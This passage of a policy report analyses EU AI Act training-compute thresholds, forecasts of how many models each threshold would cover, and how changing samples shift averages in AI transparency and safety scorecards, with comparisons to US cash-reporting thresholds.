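### Which way the covered average moves

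These facts raise or lower an average score depending on what the evaluator measures. If the score measures how carefully developers test their models, it depends more on which developers built the models than on how much compute they used.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score 70 throughout and every other developer scores 40. The counts below are real. They come from Epoch AI's list and still include older models.

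| | March 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models from the three companies | 5 of 10 | 19 of 33 |
| Average over models | 55 | 57.3 |
| The three companies among all developers | 3 of 7 | 3 of 12 |
| Average over developers | 52.9 | 47.5 |

Although no company has changed its behaviour, the average over models rises by 2.3 points because the three companies released models faster than anyone else, so they count for more in it. The average over developers falls by 5.4 points because five new developers joined the list, which lowered the three companies' weight.

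Newer developers have probably been pulling both averages down since May 2025, if they do test less thoroughly than the three leaders. Cheap hardware lets more companies cross 10^25, and the reports from Brussels suggested that many were about to. The scores above are invented, so they cannot be used to estimate how large the drop would be.

At the 10^26 threshold, efficiency could instead shift the average over models. If Anthropic trains most of its new models below it, as Sam McCandlish's statement implies, those models never enter the Californian group. Anthropic, which scores 70, then has less weight in the average, even as it releases more models. Models from less efficient developers, which need more compute for the same ability, stay in the group.

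On measures of danger, such as how often a model can help with a cyberattack, the average score of covered models is likely to rise even if every developer takes the same precautions as before. This is because a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is likely to be more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023. A regulator could mistake the higher average for a failure of the law.

The entry term in the earlier identity can change sign depending on the comparison, because it measures newcomers against continuing models or companies. A 2026 newcomer looks dangerous compared with a 2023 model still on sale, so the term is positive. If the evaluator follows companies instead of individual models, the newcomer is compared with OpenAI's or Google's latest flagship, which is probably much stronger, so the term is negative.

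Efficient models below the threshold make the uncovered group more capable each year, so the gap between covered and uncovered models shrinks even if the law's effect stays the same. An evaluator who uses uncovered models as a comparison group would then see covered models becoming relatively safer, because the uncovered models had caught up in capability.

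## Forecasts under fixed and moving thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning in April 2025, forecasts that developers will have trained between 103 and 306 AI models with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A month later, Epoch AI forecast about 235 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. In both forecasts, the number of models above a fixed threshold grows by a larger amount each year. Kumar and Manning also tested a frontier-connected threshold, set at a fixed fraction of the largest training run to date, and found that it would cover a fairly steady number of new models each year.

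### Dividing up a yearly compute budget

Kumar and Manning start from the total compute that companies will use for AI each year and work down to individual models. Their data come from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes a model if, for example, it set a benchmark record, cost more than $1 million to train or has over a million monthly users. They fitted their trends to 296 models from 2017 to 2023, leaving out 2024 because the database takes some months to catch up with new releases.

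They had two candidates for the growth rate of total compute. The compute behind notable models had grown 6.3-fold a year, but a forecast by Romeo Dean, based on the number of chips, their efficiency and the share used for AI, implied 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning trusted Dean's figure more and gave it three times the weight:

0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4 = 4.1

They then estimate that 40% of the total compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to answering users' questions and running experiments.

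The forecast used past data to divide training compute among models of different sizes. Each tenfold size range received roughly ten times as much compute as the range below it, so models within one order of magnitude of the largest took about 90% of the total, and models in the next range down took about 9%. In 2023, developers used 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP to train notable models. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10^25. Models with at least a tenth of that, including Gemini Ultra, took 1.22 × 10^26 in total, or about 90%.

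The forecast also depends heavily on how much of a year's training compute goes into the largest run. Kumar and Manning illustrate this with a hypothetical year in which developers use 10^30 FLOP on training. If the largest run takes 5% of that, there is enough compute for about 56 typical models within an order of magnitude of it. If the largest run takes 50%, there is enough for about five, because each is ten times as big. The historical share has varied from about 10% to 46%, so the forecast draws it at random between 5% and 50%.

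A computer then fills each size range with randomly chosen models until the compute for that range runs out, and counts the models above each threshold. It does this 1,000 times with different growth rates and shares. The table gives the median cumulative count and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of the results.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
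| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 in 2028 changes considerably under other reasonable assumptions. Weighting the two growth rates equally raises it from 165 to 195. Spreading compute more evenly, so that each tenfold step up in model size gets only three to five times as much compute, raises it to 359. Assuming that 90% of compute goes to training at first and 70% later gives 221, but this variant is hard to believe because it also gives 46 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had found 24. The main forecast came close, at 23, partly because Kumar and Manning had entered the known size of that year's largest model by hand.

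The forecast was also run backward for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% range. This was an easy test because the trends had been fitted to those same years.

### Building down from the largest run

Epoch AI first estimates the size of the largest training run, then the number of smaller models relative to it. Three of its six inputs determine the size of that run: the cost of the computing cluster, the compute per dollar of hardware, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest cluster costs about $3 billion at the start of 2025 and $200 billion in 2030. Compute per dollar grows by about 30% a year, and runs start at 100 days and lengthen by about 13% a year.

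The other inputs are the number of notable models in a year, the number of those that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the distribution of compute across models since 2010. Epoch AI's researchers stretch this historical distribution until the share of models above a tenth of the largest run's compute matches the second input. Then they draw each year's models from it at random and count how many pass a threshold.

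Their three scenarios change the inputs that matter most and are easiest to interpret.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Those above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26, start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Total above 10^26, 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

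In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop scaling up, perhaps because progress disappoints them. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon. The researchers checked whether the world could supply enough power for these scenarios. The median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, roughly half of what they expect all AI data centres to have. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts, even after the researchers halved its spending on the largest cluster to lower the figure. They call this plausible but unlikely.

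In the early years the number of models above 10^26 depends mostly on how many companies keep up with the leader, because 10^26 is close to the frontier. By 2030 a model of that size is average, and the total number of models matters much more. Improvements in chips and the length of runs hardly affect the count, but using the historical spread from 2010 instead of 2017 can change it by up to a factor of two.

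Epoch AI tested a simplified version on years it had held back. With data up to 2022, its forecast of the number of new models in 2024 was off by an average of five across the four highest thresholds. With data up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. Unlike the backward test above, this test measures forecasting error, and the errors are small compared with the gaps between the scenarios.

### Why the two forecasts differ

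Kumar and Manning expect 81 models above the 10^26 threshold at the end of 2028. Epoch AI's median forecast is 80 at the start of that year, about a year earlier. Much of the gap comes from different growth rates for compute. In Epoch AI's forecast, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3's level. In Kumar and Manning's, total compute grows 4.1-fold a year, but the compute available for training grows only about threefold in 2027 because the share used for training drops from 40% to 30%.

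The ranges around the two medians also mean different things. Kumar and Manning randomly sample the growth rate, the largest run's share and the spread of compute across model sizes, but they fix the share of compute that goes to training. Their range gives probabilities only if one accepts that fixed share and their other assumptions. Epoch AI's "10 to 80" spans hand-built scenarios, and nobody has assigned a probability to either end.

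Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. The database covers the largest models well but misses many smaller ones. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them counted as notable. By 2028 a model trained with 10^25 FLOP may be three orders of magnitude below the frontier, about as far behind as a 10^23 model was in early 2025. Both forecasts therefore probably undercount the models above the EU's 10^25 threshold in the later years.

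The forecasts can also include models that the EU's law does not cover, such as those sold only in China. Kumar and Manning add that video generators may not be general-purpose models. Neither forecast accounts for developers who change their plans because of the law.

### The forecasts against the counts so far

At the 10^25 threshold, model counts fit Kumar and Manning's forecasts reasonably well. Epoch AI listed 33 models in May 2025, and Kumar and Manning had forecast 32 to 64 for the end of that year. If the total has since passed 50, as the reports from Brussels suggested, it is at least near the bottom of their range for the end of 2026.

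The forecasts for 10^26 look too high. Only four models have published outside estimates above that level. The forecast was 12 to 38 by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's conservative scenario had 10. Four is a minimum, but the largest runs have also fallen well behind Epoch AI's 4.6-fold trend. Kumar and Manning's range of zero to five models above 10^27 by the end of 2026 allowed for that. If Anthropic is typical, leading developers have also been training many of their new models below 10^26.

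The true number of models above 10^26 FLOP is probably nearer to Epoch AI's conservative scenario than to its median, because developers have found ways to improve models without a much bigger main training run. Neither forecast includes this change. The conservative scenario assumed that investment would stall, but it has not.

Even if the number of covered models grew much more slowly than forecast, an evaluator could follow only a minority of them from one date to the next. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that 120 of the 165 models above 10^25 at the end of 2028 (73%) would have arrived since the end of 2025, as would 74 of the 81 above 10^26 (91%). If newcomers scored 25 points below continuing models, as in the earlier invented example, their entry alone would lower the average score of covered models by 18 points at 10^25 and 23 points at 10^26. If only half as many new models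 arrived above 10^25, they would still make up 57% of the group and lower its average by 14 points. These figures assume that every older model stays on sale. Withdrawals would increase the newcomers' share.

### A threshold that follows the largest run

A frontier-connected threshold rises whenever someone completes a larger training run. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model and, for the next three months, requires extra reporting for any new model with at least a tenth of its compute. They forecast how many models such rules would cover at three distances from the frontier. The counts below show new models in each year, with 90% ranges in brackets.

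| Year | At least 32% of the largest run | At least 10% | At least 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 6 (3–14) | 14 (7–25) | 20 (12–39) |
| 2026 | 7 (2–16) | 15 (6–29) | 22 (11–46) |
| 2027 | 8 (3–15) | 16 (7–31) | 24 (11–50) |
| 2028 | 8 (3–17) | 15 (7–35) | 23 (11–55) |

These numbers should be compared with the number of new models above a fixed threshold each year, not with the cumulative numbers in the earlier table. In the median forecasts, a threshold of 10^25 covers 32 new models in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The 10% rule covers about 15 every year.

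The count stays steady because total compute cancels out. In the invented year with 10^30 FLOP, there was room for 56 models near the top or for five, depending on the largest run's share. If the total were ten times bigger, the largest run and the models near it would be ten times bigger too, so there would still be room for 56 or five. The steady count therefore depends on the assumption that the largest run's share of training compute will have no trend after 2025. A frontier-connected threshold would cover very few models if one company pulled far ahead of the others, but it could cover more than fifty if dozens kept pace, as in Epoch AI's aggressive scenario.

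Actual counts have varied more from year to year than the forecast medians. From 2020 to 2023, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run was 7, 19, 16 and 11.

The threshold can also jump. Before Grok-3, the largest run with a published estimate was Gemini Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25, so a 10% rule would have set the threshold at 5 × 10^24. On the day xAI released Grok-3, the threshold would have moved to 4.6 × 10^25. GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25, would have gone from four times the threshold to less than half of it. Under Kumar and Manning's version of the rule, a model's status seems to depend on when its developer trained it, so GPT-4 would keep its duties while a new model of the same size would not be covered. A regulator who checked every model against the current threshold would instead release OpenAI from its duties for GPT-4 because a competitor had trained a larger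 model.

### The dispute over 10^25

The EU has kept its fixed threshold so far, though governments have been asking for a change since before the duties began. In January 2025 France asked the European Commission to update the threshold by 2 August, the day the duties were due to start (Bertuzzi and Comte 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). The French paper did not give a number, but by that summer France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*).

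Experts including AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Act already lets companies contest the presumption, but only "exceptionally". The Commission promised to brief national governments at the 18 September 2025 meeting of the AI Board, where they coordinate their work on the Act. It preferred to handle the question separately from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

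*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, called for a threshold of 10^26 before August 2025. It argued that 10^25 covered less capable models than the law intended. It also asked for an optional test based on what a model can do, since relying on compute can catch too many models and miss large gains that developers make with little compute.

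The compute threshold did not change in August 2025. In February 2026 an internal Commission document listed a revision as "tentatively scheduled for 2026" and postponed further work on the qualitative criteria for designating models with less compute, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a law firm's digest of press reports. In April Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The 2023 figure was still in place when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August.

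There was no public sign of a new threshold by late November. The AI Board met on 18 November, and the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covers a review of technical developments, support for small companies and the Board's new rules of procedure, but no change to the threshold. A draft could still be in preparation, since a short summary might not mention it.

### A review twice a year

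*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives the Commission a detailed proposal to work from. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned the report, which presents its four authors' views rather than the Commission's. One of the four is Lennart Heim, who wrote the earlier paper on thresholds with Leonie Koessler.

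They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They think compute is most useful for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and is a poor measure of a fixed level of ability because reaching that level takes less compute every year.

After the increase, the Commission's enforcement staff would review the threshold twice a year with technical experts, and could call an extra review if something unexpected happened. They would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient training methods have become. To supplement these reviews, the report suggests a threshold that moves with the frontier, either one order of magnitude below the largest known run or tied to the overall trend in large runs. Using the trend would be more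 robust and would avoid the kind of jump that Grok-3 would have caused.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled whether the threshold in their proposal should give regulators early notice of what is coming or catch every model with a certain level of ability. They also say the evidence on training efficiency is poor because the experiments cost so much, and they suggest that regulators fund studies that remove one improvement at a time and measure the effect.

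A frontier-connected threshold at 10% of the largest run would meet the target of 10 to 20 models, since Kumar and Manning expect it to cover about 15 new models a year. A single move to 10^26 would not keep the number in that range for long. In their median forecasts, about as many models exceed 10^26 at the end of 2027 as exceed 10^25 at the end of 2025, and the counts for 2028 and 2026 match almost as closely. A tenfold increase therefore delays growth in the number of covered models by about two years. The delay may be somewhat longer if growth at 10^26 has been as slow as the public record suggests.

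### What a higher threshold would cost

The case for raising the threshold rests partly on limited staff. The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about two models above 10^25 per staff member at the end of 2026, and between four and five in 2028. Above 10^26, there would be less than one per staff member this year. These ratios overstate the workload a little, since a few developers make most of the models and one review of a company's testing can cover several of them. Even so, a team that must review every model will review most of them briefly. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

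The burden on companies also matters, because testing for dangerous abilities, guarding a model against theft and reporting incidents cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. If a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028 and stronger models are free to download, an attacker would have no reason to prefer the company's model, so the precautions would do little to protect the public.

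That argument holds only if the attacker can use the stronger models. If the leading companies guard their models well and the smaller company does not, the smaller company's weaker model may be the best one a criminal can get. A model that could help someone attack a hospital network in 2025 can still do so in 2028, however large the newest models are. Erben and colleagues reply that society adapts, and that better defences, some built with newer AI, can make an old danger manageable. This is true of some dangers, but it has to be checked for each one, and the size of the largest training run doesn't show whether it is true.

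Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, contrary to the political pressure to raise it. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. At the slowest of these rates, 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would train a model about as capable as one trained with 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. To keep covering models as capable as those trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023, the EU would have to lower its threshold to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP by 2028, and would then have at least hundreds of models to supervise.

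Much of the disagreement is over the law's purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so under that definition a model far behind the frontier no longer belongs in the class. If the aim is to prevent serious harm, a model's distance from the frontier matters much less. Raising the threshold would also make the Commission rely more on its power to designate smaller models individually, and it has put off developing the criteria for doing so. Kumar and Manning mention a compromise that would keep the less risky models in scope with lighter duties and hire more regulators.

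### What each choice does to the covered group

Each of these options changes which models an average describes. Suppose ten models are covered in 2026. Five used 4 × 10^25 FLOP and each score 50 for the thoroughness of their testing, and five used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and each score 70, so the average is 60. By 2028, no developer has changed its practices or withdrawn a model, but fifteen new models have been released. Ten used 4 × 10^25 FLOP and each score 40, and five used 3 × 10^27 FLOP and each score 80.

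| Choice | Threshold in 2028 | Models covered | Average | Fate of the ten from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^25 | 10^25 | 25 | 56 | All stay |
| Raise it once | 10^26 | 10 | 75 | Five leave |
| Set it at a tenth of the largest run | 3 × 10^26 | 5 | 80 | All leave |

The same facts produce a fall of 4 points, a rise of 15 points or a rise of 20 points, with no change in how careful anyone is.

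Keeping the threshold fixed at least keeps the ten original models in the regulated set, and their scores show that nothing changed. Raising it breaks the series on a known date. Five models leave the set, and by the earlier identity, their departure accounts for 10 of the 15 points and new entries account for the other 5. The break is easy to mark on a chart, but twice-yearly reviews could produce several breaks before anyone had collected enough data between them.

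An evaluator loses the most under the moving threshold. It drops all ten original models, though their risks are the same as in 2026, and leaves no continuing models to compare. The covered group would stay small enough for a team of 36 to handle, but anyone who wanted to know whether testing had improved would have to follow developers from one model to the next.

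## Developer scorecards whose sample changed between editions

Two public scorecards rate AI developers repeatedly, and their organizers have changed the list of companies between editions. The organizers chose the companies themselves, without using a compute threshold, so the scores illustrate how a changing group moves an average but do not measure the effect of any law. Some scored models used far too little training compute to fall under the EU's stricter duties. In 2024 Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, reported training its flagship model with 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold.

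### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and partner universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies tell the public about their flagship models. The index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions worth one point each, such as whether the company discloses how much compute it used for training. Two researchers score each company independently and then resolve their disagreements, and companies can contest a score before publication.

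| Edition | Companies | Joined | Left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Inflection, Meta, OpenAI, Stability AI | – | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Adept, Aleph Alpha, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, Writer | Cohere, Inflection | 57.9 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI | Adept, Aleph Alpha, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Stability AI | 40.7 |

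The project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents the December 2025 edition as the current one.

### From 37 to 58 with the same questions

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) kept all 100 questions and the standard for each so that readers could compare the first two editions directly. The average score rose by about 21 points.

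Eight companies were in both editions, and their average rose from 39.4 to 58.3. The six newcomers averaged 57.5. Cohere and Inflection, which left, had averaged about 27.5 in 2023, calculated from the other eight scores and the overall average of 37 that Fortune (2023) reported. In the earlier identity, the continuing companies account for 18.9 points of the rise, the leaving term for 2.4 and the entry term for −0.3. The headline rise was close to the rise among companies that stayed, mostly because the newcomers happened to score about the same as them.

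Companies could decline to take part in the 2024 edition, but not the 2023 one. In 2023 the researchers scored companies using public information they found themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to prepare reports, because searching took a lot of work and could miss information. They contacted 19 companies, and 14 agreed. Cohere and Inflection, which had both scored below average in 2023, declined. If both had stayed with unchanged scores, the 2024 average would have been 54.1.

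Companies also used the reports to publish facts they had never published before, which added 14.2 points to the average score. That is a real gain in openness, but it came partly from the new way of collecting information. Comparing only the companies scored in both editions removes the effect of the changing sample but not the effect of the new collection method.

Newer models do not explain the rise in scores between editions. AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI submitted the same models both times, and their scores rose by 50, 6 and 1 points, an average of 19. The other five developers submitted different models and gained 18.8 points on average. One of the five, Hugging Face, built its 2023 model with one group of partners and its 2024 model with another, so treating it as the same developer in both editions took some judgment.

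The change in sample had a bigger effect on some parts of the index. The average score on questions about the workers who prepare training data rose from 17% to 50%. Much of that rise came from developers that use no outside data workers and earned points by saying so. Three developers did this in 2024, and two of them, Microsoft and Mistral, were new to the index. The other 11 developers averaged 36%.

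Bommasani and colleagues compared repeat companies with new ones partly because of an earlier study of face recognition. In 2017, researchers found that three companies' systems were much less accurate for some groups of people than for others. A year later those three had narrowed the gaps considerably, but two companies audited for the first time had gaps about as large as the first three had in 2017. An average over all five would have hidden much of the progress.

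### From 58 to 41 with new questions

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) announced that later editions would adjust the questions as the field changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only 9 questions unchanged, derived 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. It also raised the standard for some points. For example, in earlier editions a company earned a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

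This makes the comparison between 2024 and 2025 unusable for measuring how much companies changed. The identity still adds up, as it would for any two sets of numbers:

| Part of the change in the average | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 (unusable: questions changed) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in both editions | +18.9 | −6.1 |
| Entry term | −0.3 | −8.5 |
| Leaving term | +2.4 | −2.6 |
| Whole average | +20.9 | −17.2 |

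The average score of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell from 55.3 to 49.2. Nobody can tell how much of that 6.1-point fall came from harder questions.

The entry term remains valid despite the new questions because it compares companies scored on the same questions in the same year. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 in 2025 and lowered that year's average by 8.5 points, from 49.2 to 40.7. The leaving term likewise uses only 2024 scores. The five companies that left had averaged 62.6, which raised the 2024 average by 2.6 points.

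Part of the newcomers' low score comes from how the researchers collected the information. None of the four submitted a report, so the researchers gathered what they could find themselves, with help from an AI agent. Anthropic and Mistral didn't submit reports either, and averaged 32. The seven companies that did averaged 54.1, down from 56.0 in 2024. The overall average fell 17 points, but it fell only 6 among companies scored in both editions and 2 among those also assessed by the same method both times, though the questions still differ.

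With so few companies, one can change the average substantially. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history. The average for all nine continuing companies fell by 6.1 points, but without IBM it would have fallen by 10.8.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the decline may come from different questions, companies, reporting methods or flagship models, and they track the nine repeat companies to remove the effect of the changed company list. Even so, they begin the findings in their abstract with the fall from 58 to 40, which they call a deterioration. Stanford HAI, one of the institutes behind the index, briefly noted the new criteria when it published the same two figures.

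The paper also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information covered by the nine unchanged questions. OpenAI no longer named the company that provided its computing power. AI21 Labs reported training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure for its 2025 model. These are the most reliable signs of decline in the comparison, but the paper presents them as examples, without an average. A score based on nine questions would be crude anyway, since each would be worth about 11 points out of 100.

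### Why the list of companies keeps changing

The researchers choose companies for their importance to the industry in a given year. In 2025 they added DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, xAI as a company at the technical frontier, and Midjourney to represent image models. They left out any developer that had not released a model that year.

Refusals also changed the list. The researchers contacted 23 companies in 2025, and only 30% agreed to prepare a report, down from 74% in 2024. Microsoft declined and Stability AI did not reply, and both dropped out of the index. Of the companies that declined, one said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers still scored six companies that had not agreed to prepare a report, because leaving out xAI or Anthropic would have made the index much less useful. Scoring only volunteers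 would probably have produced a much higher average.

This matters for anyone who hopes to use the index to judge the AI Act. Wan and colleagues expect the Act's compulsory summaries of training data to raise scores from 2026. They also found that companies which signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act, scored 11.2 points higher in 2025 than companies which did not, counting xAI as a signatory although it signed only part of the code. They think the code came too late to have caused this gap, which shrinks to 4.1 points without IBM. If a 2026 edition finds signatories more open than other companies, some of the difference will have already existed in 2025.

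### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, asks a panel of experts to give AI companies a letter grade in each of six areas of safety, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting whistleblowers. The institute turns the letters into numbers (a C is 2.0 and a D is 1.0), then averages them.

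The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has grown from six companies to nine. The first edition graded Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, according to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By the third edition, announced on 2 December 2025 in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the index covered eight companies, having added DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese. The fourth edition added the French company Mistral in July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026).

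The institute's headline is a table of grades for each company, so the averages below are calculated from its numerical scores for July 2026.

| Companies in the July 2026 edition | Average score |
|---|---|
| All nine | 1.27 |
| The eight also graded in December 2025 | 1.39 |
| The six from the first edition | 1.63 |
| The three Chinese companies | 0.74 |

Mistral came last with 0.33 and lowered the average by 0.12. Together, the three companies added since the first edition lowered it by 0.36, slightly more than the step between a D and a D+. Comparing the 2024 average for six companies with the 2026 average for nine would make the industry look worse by that amount even if no company had changed.

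Chinese companies account for only part of this. Z.ai and the American company xAI were both in the first edition. Z.ai now scores about the same as Alibaba Cloud, and xAI scores lower than either. The institute gives its reviewers background on Chinese regulation so that they don't judge every company by American and European practices for publishing safety documents. The Chinese companies' grades may depend on how much each reviewer considers that background.

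### What the grades allow

The change since December 2025 can only be estimated as a range, because the 2026 report gives the earlier grades as letters, and a C+ could mean anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7. The eight companies averaged between 1.41 and 1.74 in December and 1.39 in July, a fall of between 0.02 and 0.35. The average of everyone graded fell by between 0.14 and 0.46, and Mistral accounts for 0.12 of that in either case. The change in sample could therefore explain anywhere from a quarter of the fall to most of it.

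That comparison also can't measure how companies changed, because the institute added two questions to its existing 35. Both are in the "current harms" area. One covers serious incidents and how companies responded to them, and the other covers military use. Each area is a sixth of the overall grade, so a company that dropped a full grade in that area would lose 0.17 overall, enough to account for much of the possible fall. Reviewers did mark down companies with good test results because of real-world harms, including lawsuits over suicides. A cleaner calculation would use only the other five areas, where the questions stayed the same.

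The panel also adds some noise to the grades, because it gained a new member in 2026, reviewers decide for themselves how much each question matters, and not every reviewer grades every area. The Future of Life Institute keeps most of its questions the same so that readers can track each company over time, but it acknowledges a tension between reviewers' freedom and consistency. It also acknowledges that poor disclosure is hard to tell apart from poor safety. In 2026 xAI failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition, and its grade fell from D to F. Missing answers could explain some of that drop, although reviewers also had serious complaints about xAI's conduct.

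IEEE Spectrum's summary of the first edition gives Anthropic a C, Meta a failing grade, and the other four companies a D+ or lower. The summary is too coarse to calculate an average.

The institute selects companies mainly by how capable their models are, using a public ranking, and also includes at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had fallen out of the ranking's top ten by the time of selection in April 2026, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of the company's continued investment in advanced research. If the next edition drops DeepSeek and nothing else changes, the average will rise by 0.10.

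## What older fixed thresholds in finance, merger and labour law did

The samples in the two scorecards changed because the organizers picked different companies. Under older laws on cash, mergers and employment, a fixed threshold determines who is counted, and researchers have had far better data on those laws than on AI models.

### Cash reports and the $10,000 threshold

US banks must report any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day. The Treasury set that figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. Casinos and money-transfer businesses also file these reports, which go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Police search them when investigating money laundering, fraud or drug trafficking.

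The number of currency transaction reports rose by 62%, from 12.9 million in the 2002 fiscal year to 20.9 million in 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Adjusted for inflation since 1972, the $10,000 reporting threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO found that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have removed at least 90% of the reports filed in each year since 2014. Doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have removed 65% of the 2023 reports.

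Inflation did not necessarily cause 90% of the growth in reports. People have moved from cash to cards, which reduces the number of reports, while newer software catches more cases in which several small transactions add up to more than $10,000. Changes to the rules on exempt customers probably reduced filings in 2009. GAO says only that inflation may have contributed to the growth. The threshold applied to the whole country at once, so there was no similar group without it for comparison.

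A fixed threshold also changed what a typical report was about. In 2023, police and other investigators opened about 2.3% of all reports filed over the previous decade, including 3.4% of those for more than $50,000 and 2.2% of the smaller ones. A $50,000 threshold would therefore have raised the share opened by about half, without investigators opening any more reports. But most of the reports they opened were for $20,000 or less, because small reports are so numerous. Raising an AI threshold could likewise make the average covered model look more worth supervising, while excluding models that might have provided much of the useful information.

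GAO could test higher thresholds because every report states an amount. It could not test a $5,000 threshold the same way, since banks generally don't file these reports on sums below the existing threshold. Similarly, an AI regulator that collects compute figures only from covered models will be able to work out which models a higher threshold would exclude, but not which ones a lower threshold would add.

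GAO's calculation also assumes that customers would have behaved the same way under a different threshold. Some customers split a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid a report, a federal crime called structuring that banks must report when they suspect it. In 2023, banks and other businesses filed more than 500,000 such reports about transactions below the threshold. Since 1987, banks have also had to add up related transactions over the day. The European Commission's rule that companies must add up compute from every stage of training closes a similar gap. Unlike bank customers, however, AI developers do the counting themselves.

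Banks can exempt some customers, such as companies listed on the stock exchange, from cash reports, but this has done little to limit the number of reports. Large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely use exemptions, because an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing. FinCEN estimates that a report costs about $3.40, although some banks estimate as much as $81. AI developers have much more reason to contest their status, because systemic-risk duties cost far more than a cash report. They might therefore use the EU's exemption procedure more than banks use the American one, if the Commission is willing to grant exemptions.

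### An agency that could have moved the line

The $10,000 threshold is in a Treasury regulation, so the Treasury could have changed it without a vote in Congress, but it left it unchanged for more than half a century. The European Commission has a similar power over the 10^25 threshold. A 2021 law ordered the Treasury to review the $10,000 threshold and report by January 2022, but the Treasury had not done so by July 2024. In December 2024, GAO recommended that FinCEN cut the number of unused reports, for example by raising the threshold. FinCEN agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

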